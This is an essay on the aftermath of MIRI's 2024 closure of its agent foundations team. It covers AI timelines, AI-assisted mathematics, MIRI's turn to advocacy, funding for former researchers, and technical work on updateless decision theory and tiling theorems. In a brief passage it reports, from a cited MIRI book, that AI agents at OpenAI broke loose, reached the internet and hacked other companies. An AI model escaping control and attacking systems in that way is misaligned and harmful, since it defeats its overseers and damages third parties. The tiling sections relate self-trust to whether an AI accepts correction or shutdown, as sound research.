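MIRI's estimate of the time left now looks, if anything, too long. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest gave only even odds of it arriving before 2029. The median answer in MIRI's poll, for a somewhat different milestone, was around 2032.

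If these forecasts are right, the agent foundations team would have had about three and a half years left when MIRI closed it. Supporters of the closure can reasonably conclude that a programme making modest progress each year would not have finished in time. But governments would have had no longer, and an international agreement to halt AI would also be slow to reach. Shorter timelines therefore make both of MIRI's options less likely to succeed, and favour policy only to the extent that a pause was more achievable than finishing the research.

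Events in mathematics in 2026 complicate the argument, because they affect how much research people can do in a given time. In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, a draft vision for mathematics in the Netherlands, Brune and van Erven (2026) list several famous problems that mathematicians resolved that year with substantial help from AI. They include the Erdős unit distance conjecture, on distances between points in a plane; two versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, on fluid flow; and the Riemann hypothesis, on the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November and wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check it.

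Many people took this as bad news for safety. In *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, Snider (2026) cites as examples posts by Yudkowsky and the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who feared that models able to make such leaps in mathematics would soon make them in AI research too, leaving very little time to make AI safe. Before the proof, Yudkowsky had named a solution to the Riemann hypothesis as a dangerous threshold. Snider agrees that timelines are short but does not think the proof makes disaster more likely. Snider considers it lucky that AI became superhuman at research before it could act independently across the real world.

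The same order of events gives critics of the closure a new argument. The unpublished open letter of 2024 had urged people to keep agent foundations research going so that it would be ready if AI systems could ever help with it. If AI can now do years of mathematical work in weeks, a theory that seemed decades away might be much closer, and the people who understand its open problems would be more valuable. Supporters of the closure can reply that the same systems will speed up AI development by at least as much, so there will also be less time to finish the theory.

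### Whether AI can do agent foundations research

Much depends on which kind of problem is holding the research back, because AI is now very good at problems that someone has stated precisely. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, describes how Resolution, an AI safety startup, used AI agents to translate the proof of an established theorem in geometry, the resolution of singularities, into Lean. The company needed the theorem for its research in singular learning theory. One researcher worked with agents to write a 112-page plan based closely on the existing literature, and a coordinating agent then directed other agents to carry it out. The agents wrote about 600,000 lines of Lean in about a week, at an estimated cost of $135,000. The company has already used the result to extend parts of the theory.

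AI can also do well in experimental alignment research when success can be measured. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that would reduce ten known faults in AI models, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents could check each idea against public benchmarks. Their best methods did better than those developed by 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours. Starting the agents with human ideas did not improve their results.

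Agent foundations has few such tests. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes experimental research from conceptual research, which aims to clarify what alignment means and how to achieve it. Conceptual research is harder to automate because it has no verifiable signal of progress. Some questions in decision theory and bargaining are precise enough for an AI to work on now, such as whether a proposed solution is the only one that satisfies certain conditions. Others are closer to what MIRI called philosophy problems in 2013. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem about counterpossibles follows from a definition, but it cannot check whether the definition captures what an agent ought to mean by "if I had chosen otherwise". Brune and van Erven write that the main bottleneck in mathematics is now imagination instead of finding proofs, a difficulty that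 agent foundations had from the start.

Researchers who have tried AI on this kind of theory reported limited success in 2026. In *What’s the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a LessWrong discussion that began in March, a researcher who works with David Lorell wrote that Lorell tries to hand problems to language models at least once a day on average. The models worked best as an improved search engine for finding known facts relevant to a problem. Occasionally they could combine a few such facts into a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. For anything new they were "almost always useless", because they produced relevant-sounding words that made no sense together. When someone later asked whether the newer models Fable and Sol were any different, one reply said that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code had sped up the researchers' coding dramatically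 even before Fable, but that AI was otherwise still mostly a better search engine. Another reply said Fable and Sol were definite improvements at what earlier models could already do fairly well. It was still unclear whether they could help with new theory, and tests of both were under way.

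## Where MIRI, its researchers and the money went after June 2024

MIRI could have afforded to keep its agent foundations team. In an end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) projected that it would spend $5.6 million in 2024 and finish the year with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years. The reserves were larger than it had expected because it spent less than planned and its stocks and bonds did well. That summer, a reader suggested to Demski that $10,000 a month would cover a researcher's full salary. At that rate, each researcher MIRI kept for a full year would have added about 2% to its spending. MIRI instead put its money into communications and technical governance.

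### The campaign for a halt

By December 2025 about seven people at MIRI worked full-time on communications, including Soares and Yudkowsky. According to MIRI (2025), their main project that year was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares that came out in September. It argues that everyone on Earth will die if artificial superintelligence is built with anything like current techniques. The book reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list, and its endorsers ranged from the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio to Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon. Some journalists called it a must-read and others dismissed it. Producing and promoting the book cost MIRI far more than it brought in.

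The governance team began with broad questions, such as whether anyone could monitor the computing power that frontier AI needs. In 2025 it drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. Bourgon testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons, and Aaron Scher, a researcher on the team, was invited to speak to a scientific advisory board at the United Nations. By the end of 2025, it was no longer accurate to say that MIRI produced little for an organisation of its size, as someone who liked the new strategy had complained in a comment on its June 2024 newsletter.

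It is harder to tell whether any of this has changed policy. Members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking, but MIRI wrote that it remained to be seen how much action would follow. In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders hosted an online forum on the danger from AI. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) quotes him as saying there that the Senate had not seriously discussed the threat.

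MIRI's spending rose to about $7.1 million in 2025, and it expected to have $10 million left at year's end. It wanted $16 million, two years of its projected budget, so it held its first fundraiser in six years to raise the other $6 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 donors gave $1.8 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on global catastrophic risks, added $1.6 million in matching funds. More than half of the donors were new, but returning donors gave 62% of the $1.8 million. MIRI had not known whether people who paid for its alignment research would also pay for advocacy, and these figures suggest some would. Early in 2026, an anonymous donor gave another $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. MIRI wrote that its reserves had roughly tripled.

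MIRI's new work has little to do with mathematics. In 2026 it launched AI StopWatch, a channel where its writers and analysts publish news and commentary every day. They cover jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction, hoping that readers who come for the more immediate problems will also read about extinction.

By the autumn, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned over fears that the leading companies were racing irresponsibly towards self-improving superintelligence, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026). In an autumn update, MIRI cited the resignation, calls by AI company heads and over a thousand employees for a possible slowdown, and a series of incidents with rogue AI. It wrote that the global conversation on AI had begun. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) described some of these incidents in *If Anyone Builds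 It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, writing that AI agents at OpenAI had started breaking loose in May, soon reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July.

MIRI now argues that the only reasonable course is to stop AI development altogether until someone has solved the alignment problem, but it does little work on that problem itself. Its median budget for 2026 included $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research, which includes most of its governance work.

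### Who stayed at MIRI

MIRI continued to do some alignment research. In its 2025 appeal to donors, it mentioned "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research". A May 2026 copy of MIRI's *Team* page lists 26 executives and staff, including Sam Eisenstat and Benya Fallenstein, who both have the title "Research" and may be doing some of this work. Fallenstein wrote the 2014 research agenda with Soares, so the closure did not remove everyone who had worked on the team's subject.

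MIRI's profile of Sam Eisenstat, still online in August 2026, describes him as working on logical uncertainty, the problem that logical induction addresses. According to the profile, he is exploring analogies between theories of logical uncertainty and ordinary Bayesian reasoning, and has also worked on decision theory and counterfactuals. An older MIRI biography describes him in much the same words, so the profile is weak evidence of what he does now.

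The May 2026 page does not list Demski, Garrabrant or Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, another researcher who had worked on MIRI's theory of agents. Thiergart, who had argued in 2024 that research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage, is not on it either.

In an online discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a reader asked which of MIRI's past projects had been great successes and how MIRI could tell. An employee, giving a personal opinion, replied that the agent foundations team had been "a slam dunk at the time", that it had produced a lot of good research, and that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI. The employee also considered the book a great success, and thought a big research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet even though it had produced essentially nothing.

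The employee did not explain how to measure any of this, although the reader had asked. The verdict is still compatible with the decision to close the team. The employee judged the research by its effect on how people think about agents, and a theory can become standard vocabulary among researchers without making any AI system safer. Soares and Yudkowsky doubted that such research would produce significant results in time.

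### The researchers who left

Demski first applied for grants and jobs. In the summer of 2024, about a month after losing the job at MIRI and with no funding secured, Demski also opened an account on Patreon, a website where supporters pledge a monthly sum. Demski did not expect it to become the main source of income, but liked the idea of support from many people who valued the work, rather than having to justify it regularly in grant applications. The reader quoted above proposed adding a $10,000-a-month tier, reasoning that nobody would pledge that much if the option wasn't offered. After someone signed up for the $500-a-month tier, the reader again urged Demski to add a higher one.

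Several people inside and outside MIRI had advised Demski to carry on with roughly the same research, and Demski mostly did. The main programme was tiling, the question of when an agent that can modify itself will keep certain properties, such as those that make it safe. When a reader asked whether this meant something like high-fidelity copying, Demski replied that only some properties have to survive, and that an AI might keep what matters for safety while radically changing everything else. Demski still saw the central difficulty as how to trust a successor at least as intelligent as oneself. Demski also kept working on updateless decision theory.

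Demski decided to work more openly, having found secret research at MIRI dispiriting and, for lack of outside feedback, slow. The plan was to write more on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, perhaps publish academic papers, and let the public listen to research calls, which Demski had already tried and thought was going well. Demski still thought some work should stay private, roughly the kind that could make AI dangerously more capable, and warned that a future employer might limit what could be published.

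The MIRI employee who praised the old team agreed that the institute had made secrecy the default years earlier, for fear of speeding up the arrival of superintelligence, but thought people made too much of it. The employee said MIRI does not publish full lists of its projects and budgets mainly because it wants the freedom to try unusual things without justifying each one. This explanation does not answer Demski's complaint that researchers who cannot show their work to outsiders learn more slowly.

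Demski had also hoped to speed up safety research with modern AI, and by 2026 this seemed to be working. *AFFINE a retrospective*, a report on a research seminar held that spring, quotes Demski as saying that Claude 4.8 was "over some sort of tipping point", and that it was now possible to keep going and making progress in a new way. Lorell's colleague, by contrast, found AI almost always useless for new theory. Demski's remark is one researcher's impression of a working day, and it doesn't show whether the new ideas came from Demski or the model.

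Garrabrant, who was the main author on logical induction and wrote *Geometric Rationality*, left with the rest of the team. MIRI expected the team's members to continue as independent researchers. Benson-Tilsen helped with logical induction before becoming a full-time researcher at MIRI. According to The Org's profile of him from those years, the work there covered logical counterfactuals and "reflectively stable" decision making, meaning ways of deciding that an agent would not want to replace on reflection. Appel, who devised the ROSE value, does not appear on MIRI's 2026 staff page.

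### The search for a new employer

In the weeks around the closure, the person who had drafted the open letter against it was trying to find the researchers a fiscal sponsor. This looked likely to work for most of them, but they had not settled on a leader or a common agenda. The most realistic plan was an umbrella organisation that would host individuals at first and might later grow into a team. Another commenter thought the researchers should explore separately rather than try too hard to agree on an agenda, because any agreement worth having would come out of that exploration.

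The umbrella organisation was never fully established. A group called AFFINE (Agent Foundations Field Network) applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. One of the people involved later wrote that it had received relatively little money, that there was still no new institutional home, and that individuals would probably have to keep applying for funding separately.

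The sums listed for AFFINE were small. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $165,000 for its technical research, to come from the investor Jaan Tallinn. A copy of the fund's grant list on Longterm Wiki shows another $79,000 for AFFINE under the heading "Algorithm Design". The total of $244,000 would pay two researchers $10,000 a month for a year, leaving $4,000 for other costs.

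For comparison, the fund recommended about $34 million in 2025. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* counts 89 supported organisations, which makes the average about $380,000 each. The fund's matching grant to MIRI was more than six times as large as AFFINE's two grants together. So, at least in this round, independence did not make fundraising easier for the researchers, contrary to what some people had predicted in 2024.

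### A month in Bohemia

AFFINE did hold a seminar on the subject, from 28 April to 28 May 2026, in Hostačov, a village in the Czech Republic. It covered food and accommodation for the thirty participants. The many mentors included Demski, who gave a remote talk on the ways a measure stops being useful once people aim for it, and Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism.

The organisers believed that the field lacked an adequate statement of its central problem. They thought that funding and career incentives push newcomers towards questions on which they can make visible progress in a few months, and that AI is becoming good at exactly those questions, which leaves people to find the right questions. The seminar was meant to give them time for this without requiring results.

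This was hard to arrange because participants did not believe that nobody would judge their output, and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. According to one participant, the organisers called a compulsory meeting halfway through and told everyone to stop, because they were focusing far too much on producing things to show. The organisers eventually succeeded by saying plainly that the seminar was for ambitious theory, not for anything a person could make much progress on in a month.

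There were also too few good mentors, so participants taught each other. They used an app to mark topics they could explain, and anyone who wanted to learn about, say, geometric rationality could book a session. Some participants wanted careers in governance or public communication. The organisers at first considered this a flaw in a theory seminar, but changed their minds when these participants reported that the seminar had been more useful to them than governance events.

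A month later, participants rated their willingness to recommend the seminar at an average of 9.1 out of 10, and its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem at 8.6. The organisers warned against reading much into the numbers. Enthusiasm is common after a month in a chateau with like-minded people, and it will take years to see whether any of the thirty produces useful theory. The seminar also could not pay people to think about the same problem for years, as MIRI had.

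AFFINE's organisers know this, and planned a second seminar, a longer fellowship and eventually a permanent hub that could support several research organisations. Their funding request scheduled the second seminar for January and asked for enough to pay the three core organisers the minimum wage for two months. Meanwhile, MIRI was running its own fellowship, but in governance. It offered $1,200 a week for eight weeks, according to the listing for the *MIRI Technical Governance Research Fellowship*.

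### Money for neighbouring subjects

Other training programmes included some agent foundations research. PIBBSS, whose organisers were talking to AFFINE about working together, supports speculative basic research. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a donor who gave it $25,000 compared it with MATS, a larger programme for new AI safety researchers. About half of the technical research at MATS was basic, and the donor included agent foundations in that half.

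The donor admitted that some of the work PIBBSS supports has a low chance of succeeding. It might still be critical if AI improves itself faster than expected, if people cannot rely on early AI systems to solve alignment, or if AGI takes longer to arrive than the donor thought. AGI forecasts have since shortened, which weakens the last reason. The first reason has become stronger, though a very fast takeoff would leave little time to use a new theory.

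More money was available for research on how AI systems deal with each other. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) was seeking $400,000 to expand in 2026. It planned to hire a coordinator, partly to bring together researchers on "acausal safety", which concerns agents that cannot communicate but can still affect each other's choices through prediction. Demski, Kokotajlo and Soto had written about a similar topic.

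The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* announced the largest sum, up to $10 million, for more practical research on the risks from large numbers of interacting AI agents with different owners. Independent researchers could apply for up to $300,000 in the lower tier and up to $1 million in the upper one. A single lower-tier award could be worth more than everything the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for AFFINE in 2025. Someone who studied bargaining between programs had a reasonable chance of fitting the call, but it would have been harder to make the case for a theory of logical counterfactuals.

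## Updateless decision theory after the closure

After MIRI closed its agent foundations team, Demski and a few others kept working on UDT. They wrote mostly about two weaknesses of the theory. An agent that always judges by its original prior may never learn from what it sees, and nobody had proved that such an agent would keep using UDT if it could rewrite itself.

### Possibilities the agent had not thought of

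One proposal about learning came from outside MIRI, a year before the closure. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) considered an early AI that commits to a policy before it has thought of everything that matters, perhaps because it is in a commitment race. Such an agent may be unaware of a possibility, as someone learning a board game may not know that a certain rule exists. Being unaware differs from being uncertain because the agent's prior assigns the possibility no probability.

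Their example is a game of Chicken in which the other driver moves first and predicts Alice perfectly. A normal driver dares if he expects her to swerve in response, and swerves if he expects her to dare. A reckless driver always dares. Alice's payoff depends on what she would do on seeing the other driver dare:

| Alice's policy | Against a normal driver | Against a reckless driver |
|---|---|---|
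| Dare | 0 | −10 |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 |

If p is the prior probability of a reckless driver, daring is worth −10p and swerving is worth −1, so Alice should commit to daring when p is below 0.1.

Now suppose Alice has never considered that some drivers might be reckless. She commits to daring and expects the other driver to swerve. He dares, and she realises that he might be reckless. A closed-minded agent would stick to its plan, while an open-minded agent would ask what prior it should have had if it had thought of this possibility, and follow the best policy under that prior. If Alice decides that she should have given reckless drivers a probability of 1/2, daring was worth −5, so she swerves. If she settles on 1/20, daring was worth −0.5, so she keeps daring even though the other car is coming straight at her.

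An agent that updated would swerve in both cases, because once the other driver has dared, swerving loses 1 and daring loses 10. Alice's revised prior differs from an update because it describes what she should have believed before she saw anything. In a comment on a later essay by Demski, one of the proposal's authors wrote that an agent may revise its prior because it becomes aware of new possibilities or because it changes its mind about how to set priors in general.

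Other agents can take advantage of this openness. If a normal driver knows that Alice will swerve once she has thought of reckless drivers, he can dare in order to give her the idea. She then gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues also define a version that ignores new possibilities whenever considering them would make it exploitable. But an Alice of this kind dares against everyone, including reckless drivers, even if she now thinks they are common. No version can always avoid both problems, and Macé and colleagues prefer the one that is sometimes exploited.

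Macé and colleagues did not specify how to choose the revised prior. One rule in the philosophical literature keeps the ratios between the old probabilities fixed when a new possibility appears, but critics point out that discovering the possibility may be evidence about the old ones. Macé and colleagues also left out uncertainty about mathematics. They noted that an open-minded agent might want to become closed-minded, for instance because a fixed policy would be easier for others to simulate and therefore a more effective commitment.

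### Why UDT can fail to learn

Six weeks after the closure, Demski argued in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) that UDT needs some such change even if the agent has thought of everything. Demski imagines that Omega, the predictor from counterfactual mugging, returns every week to ask for another $100, always citing the same coin toss. Had the coin landed the other way, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 each week it predicted that the agent would have given up the $100. Under the prior, paying has an expected value of $4,950 each week, so a UDT agent pays forever. After a hundred weeks, it has lost $10,000 for the sake of a world it always knew did not exist.

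A defender of UDT can accept this, since the agent would have chosen the same policy before the toss. Demski's stronger argument is about how the agent learned what problem it was in. Textbook problems give the agent a prior that matches the story, but a real agent has to work out its situation from experience, so it needs a broad prior that includes many kinds of world, including very strange ones. Demski's example is Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward agents for having a policy of updating. If the prior gives Lizard World enough weight, it can make a UDT agent on Earth refuse to pay Omega, as No-mega can in the comments on Nesov's post. Demski concludes that UDT gives the expected answer to counterfactual mugging only if nothing else in the prior interferes, and with a broad prior something probably will.

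Demski suggested a condition called Eventual Learning. At each time, the agent follows UDT with a prior updated on everything it had observed up to some earlier time. That earlier time must advance without limit, so the agent eventually takes every fact into account. Suppose the prior always lags a year behind. If Omega keeps using the same coin toss, the agent pays for a year and then stops, because its prior now includes the result. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, the prior never includes the latest toss, so the agent keeps paying. Demski wanted a learning agent to pay in the second case.

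An imaginary opponent in the essay objects that an agent like this would want to modify itself, because in its first year it would prefer to bind itself to keep paying Omega forever. The opponent also rejects keeping UDT and choosing a prior without such long-lasting connections between possible worlds, arguing that if the real world might contain them, this amounts to advising people to be deluded.

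Demski replies that UDT looks best only to an agent that trusts its prior. Suppose people knew exactly what they valued and could build an AI that ran UDT perfectly. They would still have to give it a prior, and they don't know their own well enough to write it down. If they had narrowed it down to two candidates, and acting on a mixture of them would be disastrous, they would want the AI to find out which was right and drop the other. This would be updating, and the defender of UDT in the dialogue asks for it too. Demski thinks people are in the same position as the AI, since they are still working out which prior they should use.

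This is a good reason to want a compromise, but the essay gives no formal rule for which facts an agent should update on. Demski did not endorse Eventual Learning as a requirement of rationality, and left open whether ordinary UDT could satisfy it with a suitable prior. A reviewer of the essay preferred to stay updateless about physical facts and learn about logical ones, but had not yet proved that this leads to anything like Eventual Learning. LessWrong's reference page *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski last edited in May 2026, still describes the approach only as allowing "some changes in probabilities, without fully updating on evidence".

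Demski also sketched an approach based on bargaining, which Garrabrant and Appel had both suggested. The possible worlds in the prior negotiate over the policy instead of having fixed weights. Suppose the agent has $500 and Omega will visit five times. Each payment takes $100 from the world where Omega asks for money and adds $10,000 in the other one. Ordinary UDT pays all five times. If the agent instead maximises the product of its final wealth in the two worlds, it pays twice, ending with $300 in the world where Omega asks and $20,500 in the other. The product is 6.15 million, compared with 6.1 million for three payments and zero for five.

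The calculation assumes that both worlds get nothing if they fail to agree. If the paying world could refuse and keep its $500, no deal would leave it better off, and Demski acknowledged that it would have no reason to bargain. Demski returned to the idea in November 2025 in Geometric UDT.

### An algorithm that never arrived

Appel had been working on a related problem with Demski and Soto. In *UDT1.01*, Appel, writing as Diffractor (2024), planned a series of ten posts on how to make UDT work with limited computing power. The first appeared on 31 March 2024, three months before the closure.

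The opening post explains why UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once, is infeasible to run as a program. Suppose every observation is a 0 or a 1 and the agent always has two possible actions. An agent that acts three times can face seven different histories, so it has 2⁷ = 128 policies to compare. An agent that acts five times has more than two billion policies, and one that acts ten times has about 10³⁰⁸. No search method can avoid this in general, because for any policy there is a possible environment that rewards that policy and punishes all the others.

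Appel blamed this for a decade of slow progress. People had required UDT to do well in every environment that could react to its policy, and no method can learn a class that large. UDT 1.1 seems to manage without learning only because the problem description already contains all the information about how the environment reacts. Treating that description as part of the prior does not explain where the information came from.

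Appel's main idea was therefore to borrow from learning theory, where the goal is a method that eventually does well in every environment in a restricted class. The agent would have to learn what was predicting it, how accurately, and which commitments were beneficial. Like the original UDT, it would improve its response to one situation at a time until no single change helped, then accept the result as probably good enough rather than search for the best overall policy. This gives up on coordinating the agent's responses across situations, which was the reason for UDT 1.1.

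As of December 2025, only five of the ten posts had appeared. Their topics included how to measure the influence of one decision on another and how to use logical inductors. Appel had promised the algorithm for the eighth post. In the opening post, Appel wrote that the attempt had not quite succeeded, but that it had got further than previous ones and the outlines of an algorithm were visible.

### Tiling and Löb's theorem

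Demski's imaginary opponent assumed that an agent using UDT would have no reason to change itself. Demski replied that this was only a conjecture, because there was no "tiling" theorem for UDT. A set of properties tiles if an agent with them is not motivated to change them, so they repeat over time like tiles across a floor. CDT does not tile, because a CDT agent would bind itself to take one box if it could do so before Newcomb's predictor made the prediction.

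Tiling concerns self-trust. An agent that can rewrite itself will leave its future decisions alone only if it expects them to be good. The same question arises when people decide whether to trust an AI, and when an AI decides whether to let people correct it or shut it down. In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), Demski called tiling perhaps the best-motivated approach to theoretical AI safety, but could not name anyone else who had worked on it before and still did. Demski attributed this partly to short timelines, since tiling theorems were still far from giving non-obvious practical advice.

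MIRI's early work on tiling assumed agents that reason by formal proof. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the main obstacle in 2013. Suppose an AI acts only if it can prove that the action is safe, and it considers building a successor that follows the same rule and reasons from the same axioms. To trust the successor, the AI has to argue that the successor will act only on a proof of safety, and that whatever the successor proves is true. The AI therefore needs to prove, for every statement P, "if my axioms prove P, then P is true".

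Löb's theorem rules this out, because a formal system can prove such a statement only when it can prove P. A system that could do so for every P could therefore prove anything, including "0 = 1". The AI can approve a successor that reasons from weaker axioms, but that successor can approve only one with still weaker axioms. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* reports that researchers understood quite well how to make proof-based tiling work when the chain of successors is finite, but had done far less work on agents that reason with probabilities.

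In 2013 Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning, though he did not prove that any probabilistic agent tiles. Demski came to prefer the probabilistic approach. He wrote in a comment on *Seeking Collaborators* that he had lost interest in the proof-based one because the probabilistic results could be strong enough with "much less suspicious-looking solutions". Others still used proofs. *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) considers a program that accepts provably safe successors, shows how the program fails to prove itself safe, and makes a small change that restores its self-trust.

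### The theorems in Understanding Trust

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) proved tiling theorems for UDT, apparently the first to be published. The three researchers call their results mathematical sketches. Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport had joined the work through a training programme in which Demski was a mentor.

In their model, a policy lists what the agent does on every possible observation. Some actions modify the agent, forcing it to respond in a particular way to some other observation. Each such action has a harmless imitation that looks the same from outside. For example, a robot might rewire itself with a soldering iron or only pretend to. Any policy that involves self-modification therefore has a counterpart that produces the same outward behavior without it. The robot pretends to solder, and then chooses to do what the new wiring would have made it do.

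Every theorem needs some assumption that the world is fair, because tiling would be impossible in an environment that simply punished agents for staying as they were. For UDT 1.1, Demski and his coauthors assume that two policies with the same outward behaviour are equally good. The proof is then very short, because every self-modifying policy has an equally good counterpart that doesn't self-modify, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

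Demski and colleagues found this unsatisfying because an agent that fixes its whole policy in one calculation has no later decisions to trust. They wanted a theorem that satisfied what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had called the Vingean principle, that an agent should be able to trust a successor without predicting exactly what it will do. They turned to UDT 1.0, the original version of UDT, which works out each response only when it needs it.

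UDT 1.0 can get stuck with a lower payoff, however. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, and its memory of the first press is erased before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and otherwise nothing. If the agent thinks it pressed red the first time with probability r, the expected payoff is $5r for pressing red and $10(1 − r) for pressing green, so it will press red whenever r is above 2/3. An agent that foresaw this would have a good reason to turn itself into UDT 1.1.

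The first theorem for UDT 1.0 assumes that such traps don't occur. It requires that whenever a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in it also looks at least as good to the agent. Demski and colleagues thought this assumed too much of what they wanted to show, since the agent trusts itself only because of a "bold and unjustifiable" belief that its own decisions are good.

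Their main theorem makes the agent reason about its own decision procedure instead. Suppose that a robot can solder its circuits in the morning so that it is certain to recharge in the evening. The proof shows that this cannot look better than every ordinary thing it could do in the morning:

1. By a fairness assumption, soldering is worth exactly as much as pretending to solder, given that the robot's policy is to recharge in the evening anyway.
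2. Pretending to solder is one of the robot's ordinary morning actions. Replacing it with the best of them cannot lower the value.
3. Recharging is one of the robot's evening actions. Replacing it with the best of those cannot lower the value either, and the robot is now considering the best possible pair of actions.
4. Suppose that the robot does not know which evening action belongs to the best pair, and only supposes that it will take whichever one the calculation picks. By assumption, it expects to do at least as well as if it knew.
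5. The robot is certain that it would choose the same action in the evening if it considered the evening by itself. This is also an assumption.
6. The robot already knows that it will choose its evening action in this way, so supposing that it will adds nothing. What remains is the value of the best ordinary morning action.

Each step leaves the value the same or raises it, so soldering is worth no more than the best ordinary action. The robot only has to know how it will decide in the evening, not what it will do. Proof-based agents could not establish this kind of trust because of Löb's theorem.

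### What the assumptions leave out

The result covers only very simple self-modification. Each modifying action changes the agent's response to exactly one observation, always works, and cannot trigger further modifications. An AI that rewrote its own code might change its response to every future observation at once. Demski and colleagues expect others can relax the restriction to simple modifications considerably, but not completely. An agent that learns from experience cannot learn whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea, because it never sees all the consequences.

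The fairness assumption in the first step excludes some of the situations that make commitments attractive. In a commitment race, an opponent may give way to an agent that has visibly rewritten itself but not to one that would have stood firm anyway. Soldering and pretending to solder are not equivalent against such an opponent, so the theorem doesn't apply. Macé and colleagues had the same kind of case in mind when they suggested that an open-minded agent might prefer to become closed-minded.

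Demski and colleagues consider the fourth step a particular weakness. It requires the agent to know how good its future choice will be before it knows what that choice is. They compare this to knowing the value of one's next chess move without knowing the move. The fifth step also rules out traps like the two buttons. Throughout the proof, the agent makes estimates about its own estimates. A mathematical framework allows this without contradiction, but no computer could run it.

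The theorem also measures everything by the agent's own prior, whether or not that prior is any good. In the 2024 essay, Demski predicted that an agent with a broad prior would probably "self-modify out of ignorance". This is consistent with the theorem, because such an agent would have to violate one of the theorem's assumptions, most likely one about how well it judges its own future choices.

### Thinking as a kind of observation

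A more realistic theorem would have to cover agents that are still reasoning. Demski and colleagues wanted to use logical induction, but a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, which makes them a terrible prior for UDT. The agent would have to benefit from its later reasoning the way an ordinary UDT agent can benefit from evidence.

They illustrate the aim with a variation on counterfactual mugging. The coin is biased, and every possible bias is equally likely. If it lands heads, Omega asks for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays $100 to an agent that would have paid the $10 on heads. Before the toss that counts, the agent watches some practice tosses. Suppose first that Omega considers only what the agent would have done after seeing those same practice tosses. The best policy is to estimate the probability of heads from them and pay if it is below 10/11. After ten heads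 in a row the estimate is 11/12, so the agent refuses.

Suppose instead that Omega averages over everything the agent might have seen in practice, and pays out with the probability that the agent would have given up the $10. The agent should then pay the $10 regardless of what it has seen, because its response to one set of practice tosses affects its reward after every other set. In both cases the agent follows UDT, and it acts on the evidence exactly when Omega's reasoning takes that evidence into account. This suggests a way around the bad prior. If the agent's conclusions worked like the practice tosses, UDT would use them by default and ignore them only when it had a specific reason to.

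It is hard to define an observation when the agent only thinks. Demski and colleagues propose treating the agent's entire set of beliefs as the observation. But a statement listing all those beliefs is much longer than any statement the agent has beliefs about, so the agent has no sensible probabilities for what it will think tomorrow. Sam Eisenstat, whom MIRI's staff page still listed in 2026, worked out extra rules for these very long statements, which make each change of belief look like ordinary updating. These rules are not yet enough, because an agent could satisfy them by being certain that its beliefs would never change. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few further conditions, including one proposed by Soto, would produce a tiling theorem for this setting, but did not prove one.

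### The second paper

Demski's next paper on tiling, *Communication & Trust*, dates from 2025. Garrabrant had heard Demski talk about the earlier theorems at a conference and suggested improving them by letting different instances of a UDT agent communicate. According to Demski's notes on writing the paper, the first informal proof was wrong, and several drafts followed. Demski used the paper to test how much Anthropic's Claude 4 could help fill in the details.

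In *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026), Demski called the second paper an incremental improvement on the first, which had treated self-modifying actions as a separate class with certain effects. In the second, the agent thinks that any action might disrupt its later reasoning. This is more realistic, since an agent can damage its own judgement by accident.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* addresses the weakness in the fourth step. Its first theorem shows that if the agent misjudges the value of its future choice by at most ε, no self-modification can look better than the best ordinary action by more than ε. The error does not grow through the rest of the proof. If the agent faces the problem repeatedly and learns from the results, its average error shrinks towards zero.

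That argument still requires that the agent's choice in one situation tell it nothing about its choice in another. This condition is awkward for UDT. Appel's opening post gives the example of someone who brushes their teeth late at night because they know they will face the same choice on many other nights and decide it for the same reasons. The follow-up offers two ways to drop the condition. One accepts a policy that may not be the best overall, and the other requires the agent to keep exploring its environment.

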